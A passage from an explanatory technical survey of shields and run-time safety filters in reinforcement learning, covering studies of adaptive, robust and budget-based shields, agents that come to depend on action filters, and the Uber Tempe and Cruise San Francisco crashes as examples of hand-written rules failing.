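| guarantee | estimates become exact in the limit of unlimited data | limit holds from the first training step, with 95% confidence | limit holds from the first training step, plus an allowance for estimation error |

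### An adaptive shield that the agent sometimes ignores

Brorholt and colleagues start with a shield built without data and recompute it every 1,000 episodes (training runs). The shield permits an action if the agent can then stay safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 0.95. If no action meets this threshold, the shield permits every action whose probability of safety is within 0.01 of the highest.

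At first, this fallback can make the shield very permissive, because without data many actions have almost the same worst-case risk and the shield permits them all. Later, when the agent has tried some routes often and others hardly at all, the shield may block some actions permanently.

They compared several ways of estimating the probabilities. One uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives intervals with a statistical guarantee but needs a great deal of data. If the event never occurs, a single two-sided 95 per cent Hoeffding interval needs more than 18,000 trials to bring its upper end below 1 per cent, compared with 368 for Clopper-Pearson. Their default method, which has no such guarantee, starts with a wide interval, gives it the weight of 5 to 10 earlier observations, and shifts it as new data arrive. An interval that starts as almost 0 to 1 has an upper end of about 0.09 after 100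 trials without an accident.

A shield can also use the lower end of each interval, which makes it optimistic. If an action's risk lies between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, an optimistic shield permits the action, while a robust shield, which uses the upper end, blocks it. Permitting such actions produces evidence about their risk quickly, but it also causes some accidents.

A robust shield can prevent the agent from collecting evidence about the actions it blocks, so the agent takes a random action on 5 per cent of steps, choosing from all actions, including blocked ones. In a state with four actions, it tries a particular blocked action about once in 80 visits. Collecting 59 trials of that action, enough to bring the upper bound on the risk of an immediate accident below 5 per cent, takes about 4,700 visits, and collecting 299 takes about 24,000. When Brorholt and colleagues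 restricted the random choices to permitted actions, the agent eventually stopped trying new ones. In two of the five test environments, this kept it from finding better routes.

The random steps rule out a strict guarantee during training, because any of them may be fatal. An episode of 100 steps contains five random steps on average.

One test environment rewards the agent for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it. The table shows the final policies' results, averaged over 100 repetitions. Unless stated otherwise, the adaptive shield looked 100 steps ahead.

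| shield | reward | unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| computed from the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| adaptive, updated every 250 episodes | −2.32 | 0.0% |
| adaptive, updated every 1,000 episodes | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| adaptive, updated every 2,000 episodes | 12.92 | 8.2% |
| adaptive, updated every 1,000 episodes, looking 6 steps ahead | 24.61 | 47.1% |

With the default settings, the adaptive shield was about as safe as the one with the true probabilities, but its agent earned less than half as much reward. More frequent updates made the agent safer here but reduced its reward. But in another environment, where an ant has to get past a predator, updating every 250 episodes led to both lower reward and more unsafe episodes than updating every 2,000.

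The agent's safety also depends on how far ahead the shield looks. In an environment with a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, shields that looked at most 75 steps ahead let the agent take the dangerous road, and 40.1 per cent of its episodes were unsafe. When the shield looked at least 100 steps ahead, no episodes were unsafe.

In a collision-avoidance task for aircraft, the final policies were unsafe in 8.3 per cent of episodes, above the limit of 5 per cent. Brorholt and colleagues trace this to an imperfect route that the agent found early. Repeated use had narrowed its uncertainty intervals, so it looked safer than alternatives that the agent had barely tried, and the shield restricted the agent to it. An optimistic shield, which let the agent explore the alternatives, led to safer policies in this task. Caution about unknown actions can therefore make an agent less safe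 if the known ones are worse.

If the agent keeps visiting every transition, the estimates approach the true probabilities as the number of visits to each grows without limit. This result does not establish how safe the agent is after any particular number of episodes.

### A robust shield with evidence from a simulator

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* avoids the problem by running the trials in a simulator before training. The simulator runs every action in every state between 10 and 20,000 times. For a model with 1,000 states and four actions in each, the upper figure means 80 million samples. No shield is active in the simulator, so every action is tried, and accidents there do no harm.

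The counts give intervals that are all correct with 95 per cent confidence. The shield permits exactly the policies that keep the total risk within the limit under every model compatible with the intervals.

This seems to contradict a theorem in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. According to the theorem, a shield that decides from the agent's path so far and its current choice cannot both enforce a limit on total risk and leave every safe policy unchanged.

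For example, suppose the agent enters a left or a right room, each with probability 0.5, and each room has a harmless door and a fatal one. The limit on total risk is 0.5. A policy that opens the fatal door in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but a policy that opens it in both always ends in an accident. When the agent tries to open the fatal door in the left room, the shield cannot determine what the agent would have done in the right room. If the shield permits the fatal door in both rooms, the agent can exceed the limit. If it blocks the fatal door in either room, it interferes with a policy that is within the limit.

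The robust shield solves this by making the agent choose in advance, with each action, a violation budget for every possible next state. This budget is the probability of an accident that the agent may still incur. The shield permits the choice if the worst-case average of the new budgets does not exceed the current budget. Each new budget must also be at least the lowest worst-case risk achievable from that state.

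Before the fork, the agent has a budget of 0.5. It can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, because these average 0.5. It may then open the fatal door in the left room but not in the right. It can also do the reverse, but it cannot assign 1 to both rooms, because the average would be 1.

Suppose the probability of entering the left room is known only to lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Assigning 1 to the left room and 0 to the right could now produce an average of 0.6, which is above the limit of 0.5, so the shield rejects it. Since 0.6 × 0.83 ≈ 0.5, the agent can assign at most 0.83 to the left room, so it may open the fatal door there at most 83 per cent of the time. More data would narrow the interval and bring this figure closer to 100 per cent.

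The paper proves that every policy that follows the shield stays within the limit under all the compatible models. It also proves that the shield permits a policy almost as rewarding as any that is safe under all of them. The second result requires that each sequence of events the shield can observe corresponds to only one sequence in the real environment. As the data accumulate, the best permitted policy approaches the best safe policy for the true probabilities.

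The guarantee involves two different probabilities. If the limit on risk is 1 per cent, a correct shield allows at most one accident in a hundred runs on average. The 95 per cent confidence is that all the model's intervals contain the true values. In up to one in twenty attempts at collecting data, at least one interval may miss, and the limit on risk may then not hold during training or afterwards. The intervals also describe the simulator, so if the real tiles are more slippery than the simulated ones, more samples will make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

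The experiments used three random seeds and two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and Pac-Man. At every sample size where robust shields existed, they met the required level of safety. With too few samples, no robust shield could satisfy the rule, so training could not begin. Agents with shields based only on observed frequencies often earned high rewards, but they frequently broke the safety limit when samples were few.

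Each test of a policy used 15 episodes, which is too few to confirm a low risk. By the calculation behind the 299 trials, 15 episodes without an accident give an upper bound of 18 per cent on the risk. The proof is therefore stronger evidence of safety than the measured success rates.

### A budget that the agent spends while learning

ProSh is for agents with neither a model nor a simulator. The designer assigns a cost to each unsafe event, and ProSh keeps the expected cost of a run within a budget. If an accident costs 1 and ends the run, and later costs are not discounted, the expected cost is the probability of an accident, so the budget works like the robust shield's.

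A second neural network, the backup critic, estimates the lowest expected cost the agent can achieve after each action. The agent proposes a probability for each action, and the shield checks whether the expected cost is within the budget. If it isn't, the shield mixes in just enough of the action the critic rates as safest to meet the budget. Suppose the budget is 0.5, the agent proposes an action with an estimated cost of 0.8, and the safest action has an estimated cost of 0.2. The shield then gives each action a probability of one half, because the average of 0.8 and 0.2 is 0.5.

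With this mixing, an untested action need not stay blocked. Suppose the risk budget is 0.01, the safest action carries no risk, and the critic wrongly rates an untried action as certain to cause an accident. If the agent proposes the untried action, the shield still lets it through one time in a hundred. At that rate, 299 trials take about 29,900 visits, so the critic's error can be corrected, but only slowly. If the safest action uses up the whole budget, the shield never lets the untried action through.

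ProSh also runs special training episodes in which the agent acts under the shield up to a certain step, then switches to a backup policy that tries to minimize cost. From these episodes, the critic learns what cost can still be avoided from the states the agent reaches.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the expected cost of a shielded policy is at most

starting budget + 2Δ/(1 − γ),

where Δ is the critic's largest error in any state and γ is the discount factor for costs. The bound holds at every point in training, but it is useful only if Δ is small. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 adds 2 to the permitted cost and an error of 0.1 adds 20. The agent cannot measure Δ, because the largest error may be in a state it has never visited. One of the conditions under which Δ is known to shrink to zero is sufficient exploration, which is exactly what a strict shield can prevent.

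The proof that shielded policies can achieve the best possible reward covers only deterministic environments. The fork shows how they can fall short when chance is involved. ProSh calculates the next budget from the critic's estimates, so the agent cannot assign different amounts to the two rooms. With a budget of 0.5 and no discounting, it gets 0.5 in each room and can open each fatal door half the time. Suppose the fatal door earns 10 on the left and 1 on the right before the accident, and the harmless doors earn nothing. The agent can then achieve an expected reward of 2.75, while the robust shield would let it assign the whole budget to the left room and achieve 5.

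Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested ProSh on six simulated robot tasks, using three random seeds per task, and compared it with five other algorithms for learning under cost limits. The limit was 10 in four tasks and 5 in the other two, so the tests concern keeping unsafe behaviour within bounds and provide little evidence about very rare accidents.

In two tasks where a robot has to run fast without exceeding a speed limit, ProSh stayed within the cost limit throughout training. In two tasks where a robot has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, its average cost was below the limit, but the spread between runs extended above it. Only one competitor, PPO-Saute, was consistently safe there, and it earned almost no reward. Two other competitors earned more than ProSh but exceeded the limit. In the remaining two tasks, where a robot circles inside a boundary, ProSh exceeded the limit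 during the first few steps of training, when the critic had the least data, and then came within it.

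## What an agent learns when a filter corrects its actions

When ProSh mixes in a safer action, or the water-tank shield closes a valve that the agent chose to open, the action that takes effect differs from the one the agent chose. The learning algorithm has to record one of the two, and the designer has to decide whether to penalize the agent for being corrected. These choices affect whether the agent learns to act safely or comes to depend on the filter.

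Control engineers use the term run-time assurance for a monitor that overrides unsafe commands during operation. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to test how such a filter affects learning. (An ablation study removes parts of a system one at a time to measure what each contributes.) They had tried to repeat published comparisons of safe learning methods and found that some favoured the new method, for example by giving only its agents easier starting positions. When they made the conditions equal, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

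### Two actions that look equally good

Suppose an agent is steering a spacecraft toward a station. It can approach slowly, for a reward of 1, or fast, which causes a crash and gives a reward of −10. A filter changes every "fast" to "slow". At first the agent chooses each action half the time.

If the learner credits the chosen action with the reward that followed, as in the water-tank example, both actions earn 1 and the agent does not learn to prefer "slow". If someone then removes the filter and the agent still chooses "fast" half the time, its expected reward drops from 1 to −4.5.

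A penalty for each correction breaks the tie. With a penalty of 0.1, "fast" earns only 0.9, and training shifts the policy towards "slow". But in most tasks the unsafe choice has some advantage, such as an earlier arrival. If that advantage is worth more than the penalty, the best policy still relies on the filter. A penalty can also slow learning, as it seems to have done in one of the grid worlds of Alshiekh and colleagues.

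The learner can instead record the action that the filter carried out. It then records every attempt as "slow" and collects no data about "fast". If it stores one estimate per action and both start at 0, it soon prefers "slow". If the estimate for "fast" starts at 2, the learner keeps choosing "fast" and never corrects the estimate.

A fourth option is to record both actions, the executed one with its real result and the rejected one with a simulated result, here −10. Hamilton and colleagues describe it but leave testing for later work.

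### Four filters and a docking spacecraft

The filters differ in how they detect danger. An explicit filter checks the predicted next state against a set of safe states that engineers worked out beforehand. An implicit filter simulates a backup controller taking over after the proposed action, and intervenes if the simulated behavior breaks a rule.

The filters also differ in how they correct an action. A simplex filter hands control to the backup controller. An active set-invariance filter (ASIF) makes the smallest change to the command that keeps the system safe. Combining the two choices gives four filters.

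In the main task, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from another and has to come within 20 metres of it at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The speed limit falls as the spacecraft approaches, from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres. The agent earns a reward of 0.0125 for each metre of progress and 1 for docking, and loses 1 if it crashes, leaves the area or runs out of time. The task has two-dimensional and three-dimensional versions. In a simpler task, the agent has to keep a pendulum upright, with only the implicit simplex filter.

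Hamilton and colleagues used two learning algorithms, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC). PPO is on-policy, meaning it learns from actions drawn from its current policy. SAC is off-policy, so it can also learn from actions chosen in other ways. The researchers ran each setting with ten random seeds and tested each trained agent 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

### Results with the filter on and off

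The table shows results for PPO in two-dimensional docking when the learner recorded the chosen action. The last column gives the average number of steps per run that broke the speed limit once the filter was off.

| training | docked, filter on | docked, filter off | violations, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| explicit simplex, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| explicit simplex, penalty | 88% | 89% | 1 |
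| implicit simplex, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| implicit simplex, penalty | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| explicit ASIF, no penalty | 96% | 23% | 127 |
| explicit ASIF, penalty | 93% | 80% | 153 |
| implicit ASIF, no penalty | 96% | 19% | 115 |
| implicit ASIF, penalty | 95% | 77% | 156 |
| no filter, no penalty | 49–73% | 20–47% | 126–144 |
| no filter, penalty for speeding | 67–91% | 68–93% | 1 |

Without a penalty, agents trained with either ASIF docked in 96 per cent of runs with the filter on and in about a fifth of runs with it off. Agents trained with the explicit simplex filter docked almost as often with it off as with it on, but they were speeding for about two thirds of each run, which the docking rate alone would not show.

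A fall in performance alone does not prove that training with the filter caused the dependence, because agents that had never trained with a filter also docked more often when one was on. They had not learned the speed limit either. The share of time spent speeding is better evidence. With the filter off, unpenalised agents that had trained with a filter were speeding 67 to 93 per cent of the time, compared with 37 to 51 per cent for those trained with neither a filter nor a penalty.

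The last two rows give ranges because Hamilton and colleagues trained four batches of ten agents in each of these settings, one batch for each filter. Training was the same for all four batches in a setting, but the docking rates of the penalised batches still ranged from 68 to 93 per cent with the filter off. Differences of up to 25 points between filters may therefore be due to chance. The violation counts are more reliable, since all four penalised batches averaged about one violation per run.

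The penalty for corrections ended the speeding only with the explicit simplex filter. It probably failed with the other filters partly because each correction subtracted only 0.001 from the reward, as much as the agent earned by moving eight centimetres closer. The explicit simplex filter may have been an exception because its agents also incurred a larger penalty for speeding. Agents trained with this filter but without the correction penalty had an average return of −22.5 even with the filter on. Under the published reward, a total that low requires about 240 steps above the speed limit, so the filter apparently acted only after the craft had slightly exceeded the limit. Each such step subtracted at least 0.1, a hundred times as much as a correction. If the speeding penalty also applied in training with the correction penalty, as the reward table suggests, agents using this filter had a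 much stronger reason to slow down.

Hamilton and colleagues offer a different explanation. A simplex filter intervenes only at the last moment, which lets the agent explore more, while an ASIF makes small corrections that keep the agent away from the limit. The ASIF's corrections are also so good that the agent may come to depend on them. If the agent always commands full thrust and the filter reduces this to the fastest safe command, the agent gains little by learning to choose that command itself.

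In the three-dimensional version, penalised agents trained with one of three filters docked in 89 to 93 per cent of runs when the filter was removed, with one to six violations per run. The fourth filter, the implicit ASIF, intervened at almost every step. Agents trained with a penalty for speeding but no filter docked in 80 per cent of runs without the implicit ASIF and in 3 per cent with it.

The pendulum agents that recorded their chosen actions hardly depended on the filter, with or without a penalty. A fall ended the run, and the agent lost all later rewards, so the best policy was already safe. Agents are more likely to depend on the filter when breaking the rule earns more reward, as speeding did in the docking task.

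### When the learner records the filter's action

PPO agents that recorded the filter's action docked in at most 3 per cent of runs with the filter on and never without it. Without the filter, they kept the pendulum up for an average of 65 out of 200 steps, while SAC agents trained in the same way kept it up for all 200.

PPO assumes that the recorded actions came from its own policy, but here they did not. Yang and colleagues found a similar mismatch in rejecting shields. If the filter's action turns out worse than expected, PPO makes that action less likely, which can move the policy further towards the unsafe proposal. SAC does not assume that the actions came from its own policy. Hamilton and colleagues instead suggest that the filter kept the PPO agents from exploring enough.

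They also conclude that on-policy algorithms benefit more from a filter. The docking results are weak evidence for this, because SAC largely failed to learn the task even without a filter. The reward values had been chosen with PPO in mind.

Overall, training without a filter and penalising violations was the most effective method. If violations are unacceptable even during training, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using a filter and penalising the agent whenever the filter corrects it.

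### Masks and penalties when most actions are invalid

Training with penalties alone works only if the agent finds enough good actions by trial and error. Huang and Ontañón tested this in their resource-harvesting game. To give a command, the agent first selects a square, and usually only two squares contain a unit it can command. A random selection is valid one time in eight on the smallest map and one time in 288 on the largest.

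The experiment compared masking invalid commands with penalizing each one by 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1, using four seeds. The maximum return from harvesting the original resources was 40.

| map | trained and tested with a mask | best result with any penalty | mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

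On the smallest map, a penalty of 0.01 eventually worked as well as the mask, but learning took longer. A penalty of 1 produced agents that gave no invalid commands there but also harvested nothing, having learned what to avoid before learning how to earn a reward.

Agents trained with a mask and then run without it still did far better on the three larger maps than any agent trained with penalties. Masked training had taught them a useful policy for valid commands, but not which commands were invalid.

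*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* proves that, when an agent trains without a mask, updates that lower the probability of invalid actions can also make a valid action's probability fall exponentially in states the agent has not yet visited. To reduce dependence on masks, the paper also tests training the network to predict which actions are valid. In experiments on three games, adding this task gave better results than masking alone and allowed the agents to act without a mask after training.

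### A filter that improved learning

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues found in *Learning When to Act* (2026) that a filter can also improve control. Their agents choose a command and how long to hold it before the next update. Each update uses sensing, computing and network capacity, so fewer are better as long as the system stays stable. The main performance measure is the mean inter-sample interval, a running average of the time between updates that gives each new interval a weight of one fifth.

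The filter predicts the angle at the next update from the current angle, its speed and its acceleration. Suppose the pendulum leans by 0.05 radians, is falling at 0.3 radians per second and receives no torque, which gives an acceleration of 0.75 radians per second squared. If the agent wants to wait 0.4 seconds, the predicted angle is

0.05 + 0.4 × 0.3 + ½ × 0.4² × 0.75 = 0.23 radians.

The predicted angle is over the limit of 0.15 radians, so the filter substitutes a backup command and the shortest interval, 0.05 seconds. The agent also loses 100 points. An interval of 0.2 seconds would give a predicted angle of 0.125 radians, which the filter permits.

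Haroon and colleagues compared agents trained with this filter and agents trained with neither the filter nor its penalty.

| task | interval with filter (seconds) | interval without filter (seconds) | ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| pendulum | 0.385 | 0.266 | 1.45 |
| pole balanced on a cart | 0.308 | 0.167 | 1.84 |
| drone in a vertical plane | 0.281 | 0.222 | 1.27 |
| drone in three dimensions | 0.302 | 0.310 | 0.97 |

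On the cart, the longer interval means about 160 updates in a 50-second run instead of 300. On the three-dimensional drone, the filter did not lengthen the interval, but the agent trained with the filter rolled about half as much.

The first three rows are averages over three seeds, and the last comes from one seed. The figures are for the best version of each agent saved during training. By the end of training, the filtered agents' average interval on the cart had fallen to 0.150 seconds, so the advantage depends partly on stopping training at the right time.

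A filter can help here because it lets the agent survive its mistakes. With the filter, an agent that waits too long loses 100 points and the run continues. Without it, the same mistake can end the run and lose the agent 1,000 points, which discourages the agent from trying long intervals.

In another test, agents received an adjustable penalty when the predicted angle exceeded the limit, but no filter replaced their actions. In the first three tasks, these agents' intervals were 21 to 52 per cent shorter than those of the filtered agents. This suggests that the correction itself helped, although the penalties also differed in size.

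### Why the two control studies seem to disagree

The studies mostly compared different things, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. Haroon and colleagues tested the filtered agents with the filter on, and apparently did not remove it after training. Comparing filtered agents with the filter on to agents that never had one also favours the filter in two-dimensional docking. There, PPO agents trained without a penalty docked in 85 to 96 per cent of runs with the filter, compared with 20 to 47 per cent for those that never had it. The agents' dependence on the filter appeared when Hamilton and colleagues turned it off.

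The agents also had different incentives to avoid corrections. On Haroon and colleagues' pendulum, an agent could earn at most 10 in one step, so a correction took away as much reward as ten perfect steps could earn. The backup also used the shortest interval, which reduced the reward further. In the docking task, a correction barely reduced the reward and could help the agent approach as fast as the rules allowed.

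The choice of algorithm also mattered, but the two studies had opposite results. PPO reached an interval of only about 0.09 seconds on Haroon and colleagues' pendulum, while the best off-policy agents reached 0.397 seconds. The researchers suggest that off-policy algorithms learn more easily from rare, large penalties because they can reuse stored experience. Neither study shows which kind of algorithm generally works better with a filter.

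Both studies used simulated systems whose state consists of 2 to 12 numbers. The tie between two actions in the spacecraft example follows from arithmetic, so it does not depend on the size of the task. But the ranking of the four filters, the comparison of algorithms and the improvement by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84 come only from these small simulations. The advantage of masks over penalties was also found in simulation, using games.

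Haroon and colleagues also tested whether an agent that no longer triggers the filter can still need it. The filter never intervened when they tested one trained agent with the pendulum's original mass. When they made the pendulum 30 per cent lighter, the filter intervened at 30 per cent of steps, and every run stayed stable. Training with varied masses reduced the interventions to zero for the lighter pendulum. The filter still intervened at 6 per cent of steps when the pendulum was 30 per cent heavier than the original, about as often as without the varied training.

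## Driving rules that fired in the wrong situation

The filters in those control experiments acted on simulated machines, but on a public road, a rule has to act on the output of the sensors and perception software. In two crashes that investigators have examined in detail, hand-written rules worked as intended and still made the outcome worse. In Tempe, Arizona, a rule held back braking, and in San Francisco, a rule made a stopped car move with a person underneath it.

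### A second without braking in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was testing with its own automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. An employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it.

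The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the events from the car's data. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system tracked her from then on. But its perception software, a kind that developers normally train on labelled examples, never classified her as a pedestrian.

| seconds before impact | speed (mph) | classification | predicted path |
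|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | vehicle and unknown object by turns | along the next lane and stationary by turns |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
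| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The wrong labels were perception errors, but two design rules for predicting where an object would go made them dangerous. The first discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed. Calculating a velocity takes at least two positions, so the software treated the woman as stationary after almost every change. The second gave each class a typical goal, so the software predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would follow the lane and that unknown objects would stay where they were.

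Even with a correct label, the software might not have predicted the crossing. It gave pedestrians an explicit goal only when they were near a crosswalk, though elsewhere it could infer from their movement that they were crossing if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The designers had used a traffic regulation, that people should cross at crosswalks, to predict where people would cross.

### Rules for an emergency

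The system recognised an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, and another set of rules then took effect. Uber defined an emergency as one where preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), or braking that increased by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. In an emergency, the system held back braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression", while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the operator took over sooner. It did not alert the operator when that second began.

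After the one-second delay, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. An emergency was defined as a case in which braking within those limits could not prevent a collision, and the delay brought the car closer still. The system could therefore brake hard only if the danger had eased, for instance because a pedestrian had moved out of the way. The rules left most real emergencies to the human operator, whom Uber regarded as the main safeguard. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car struck the woman at 39 mph.

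Action suppression was a hard rule that blocked emergency braking for one second. Removing only this rule would have triggered the alert a second earlier, but the car still would not have braked hard, because the next rule prohibited it.

Even without the two rules, the limit on how fast braking could build up would have restricted how much the car slowed. If braking grows by 5 metres per second squared each second and the brakes respond without delay, a car loses only 8 mph in 1.2 seconds. Uber later raised that limit to 20, which would have doubled the loss to 16 mph. The car actually lost about 4 mph. Predicting the woman's path earlier and more accurately would have helped far more than any change to the last 1.2 seconds.

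### What the wait protected against

Uber told investigators that it introduced action suppression because of false alarms, in which the system detects a hazard that isn't there and makes a violent manoeuvre. A car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a collision from behind. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not attribute these collisions to needless braking, but they show that the test cars were vulnerable to being hit from behind. *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024), a later recall notice from another company, Cruise, warned that 1,194 of its vehicles might brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from the rear.

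Suppose a car has one false alarm every 100 miles and one real emergency every 100,000. A rule that makes the car wait a second after each alarm would be right a thousand times for each time it may be fatal. The rule will do well in nearly every test, and a system trained on the same driving record could also learn to wait if its training counted every mistake equally. Driving data can't determine how many needless stops one prevented death is worth, so the designer has to decide.

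The one-second wait also depended on an attentive operator. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one in the autumn of 2017, and on the car's last trip the operator spent 34 per cent of the time it was moving looking down towards the centre console. Nobody was ready to brake while the system waited, so the rule failed because of a condition outside the software.

Uber already had the data it needed to write better rules for predicting paths. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and people often cross roads away from crosswalks. After the crash, Uber updated the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and to treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal. In Uber's simulation, the new software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, started braking more than 4 seconds before it and avoided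 the crash. Because the new version also classified her correctly, the simulation doesn't show how much the better rules would have helped if the software had still misclassified her.

Uber also removed action suppression, gradually shortening the wait while it tested the effect. It reported no increase in hard braking caused by false alarms. But by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, so this result is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph.

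### A pull-over with a person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing at an intersection against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi began braking a quarter of a second before it hit her, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her roughly 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She was severely injured.

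The main public account of the crash comes from Cruise (2024), which released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent in a filing with a California regulator. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients include both Cruise and General Motors, and the published version of the technical analysis omits long passages as confidential. The safety engineer Philip Koopman reconstructed the crash independently, but from the same documents. No outside investigator has published a reconstruction from the raw data.

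Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) describes the rule that moved the car. After a collision, one part of the software determined whether the car pulled over or stayed still, based on who or what else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over to reduce risk and disruption to traffic. A car stopped in a traffic lane can cause a second collision or block an ambulance, and San Francisco officials had already complained that Cruise's cars obstructed emergency crews.

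Exponent traced the movement to two false inputs. The first was the type of collision. The car had hit the woman with its front bumper and run over her, but the software recorded a side impact, so it pulled the car over instead of making an emergency stop. In a passage quoted by The Autopian, a car magazine, Exponent explains that just before the impact the relevant lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, detected only the woman's raised leg, bent towards the adjacent lane. The rest of her body was hidden from them, so the software's estimate of her position was wrong both at the impact and while she was under the car.

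The second false input came from the map, where the edge of the outermost lane was mislabelled. The pull-over rule required the car to stop in that lane. It had already done so, but because of the map error the software rejected the position and looked for another. According to Exponent, the car would probably have stayed where it was if the map had been correct, even after the false report of a side impact.

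As in Tempe, the software's classification of the woman wavered. According to Exponent, this did not affect the pull-over, because the rule treated anything other than a vehicle like a pedestrian. The rule had no similar protection against an error in the woman's position.

### A better rule without more data

Better perception would have prevented the dragging, but the rule was also at fault. It let the car move based on one uncertain judgement about the collision, without checking for a person underneath. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that the car should have stayed still until Cruise's remote assistance staff approved any movement, because it had tracked a pedestrian who was then struck a few feet away and disappeared from tracking. The staff were connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over.

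He also criticises how engineers define the manoeuvre's goal, a "minimal risk condition". The term means only a stable stop that is supposed to reduce the risk of a crash. No one has to show that the stop, or the movement needed to reach it, carries the least risk available.

Another automatic check ended the dragging. The woman's legs made one wheel turn at a different speed from the others, and 5.8 seconds after the impact the accumulated difference put the car into a degraded mode that made it stop. It came to rest three seconds later. Koopman notes that without this check the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The check worked even though no part of the software had recognised a person under the car.

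An agent learning how to respond to such a collision would have had almost no examples to learn from. By Cruise's count, this was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than five million miles. The company then spent about three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations to find out when the fault could recur, and said the search took that long partly because the circumstances were so rare. Simulation could supply training examples, but only if someone first thought to simulate a person lying low in front of the car.

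A designer can write Koopman's rule without such examples. It requires the car to stay still after possible contact with a person, because being dragged is much worse than a blocked lane. The rule would leave more cars stopped in traffic, some of them after harmless contact. Comparing the two defaults on evidence would require counting the people hurt by cars that moved and the second collisions with cars that stayed, and both counts would be tiny.

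Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said that a car with the updated version would have remained stationary in the San Francisco crash. The recall report doesn't explain how the new version chooses between moving and staying still.

### Hand-written checks over a learned driver

Before the collision in San Francisco, the taxi might have been safer with a hard rule to slow for anyone in a crosswalk, however confident its predictions of their movements were. The woman took 2.6 seconds to cross the taxi's lane, during which the taxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph. A machine-learned model predicted that she would be out of the way when the taxi arrived. She did leave the lane in time, but then stopped in front of the other car. Koopman argues that the acceleration was inconsistent with California law, which requires drivers to slow down or otherwise take care when they approach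 a pedestrian in a crosswalk. NHTSA, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, had identified two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks.

Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, measured the effects of a layer of such rules. At Woven Planet, Toyota's self-driving division, they trained a neural network to imitate 300 hours of human driving. They argue that the network and the rules complement each other, because a formula that balances comfort, safety and progress in every traffic situation is very hard to write, while rules against hitting anything or running a red light are much easier.

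At each step, the network proposes a trajectory (a sequence of positions and speeds for the next few seconds), and the rules check it.

1. The acceleration, steering and changes in both must stay within limits that the team took from tests on real vehicles.
2. The trajectory must not run a red light or stop sign, violate another vehicle's right of way or leave the drivable surface.
3. It must not overlap with the predicted positions of other road users, and it must keep a minimum distance and time gap.

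The car follows the trajectory if it passes the checks. Otherwise, a conventional program generates alternatives that keep the car in its lane, such as holding the speed, keeping a distance or making an emergency stop. The system discards those that fail the same checks and follows the remaining one closest to the network's proposal. This is similar to the filter in the docking experiments that made the smallest safe correction.

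The team tested the system on recorded traffic in a simulator. The table gives events per 1,000 miles.

| event | learned planner alone | with hand-written checks |
|---|---|---|
| collision | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| close call | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| uncomfortably hard braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| driving much more slowly than the human had | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The checks reduced collisions by 95 per cent. The network had often cut corners too closely, and it tended to treat all vehicles as similar in size, which led it towards buses. A check for overlap handles buses correctly without more examples of them. The checks helped most when the network had little training. Networks trained on less than 50 hours of driving had many more collisions on their own, but the checks kept the rate near zero. KBANN's rules had also been most useful when examples were scarce.

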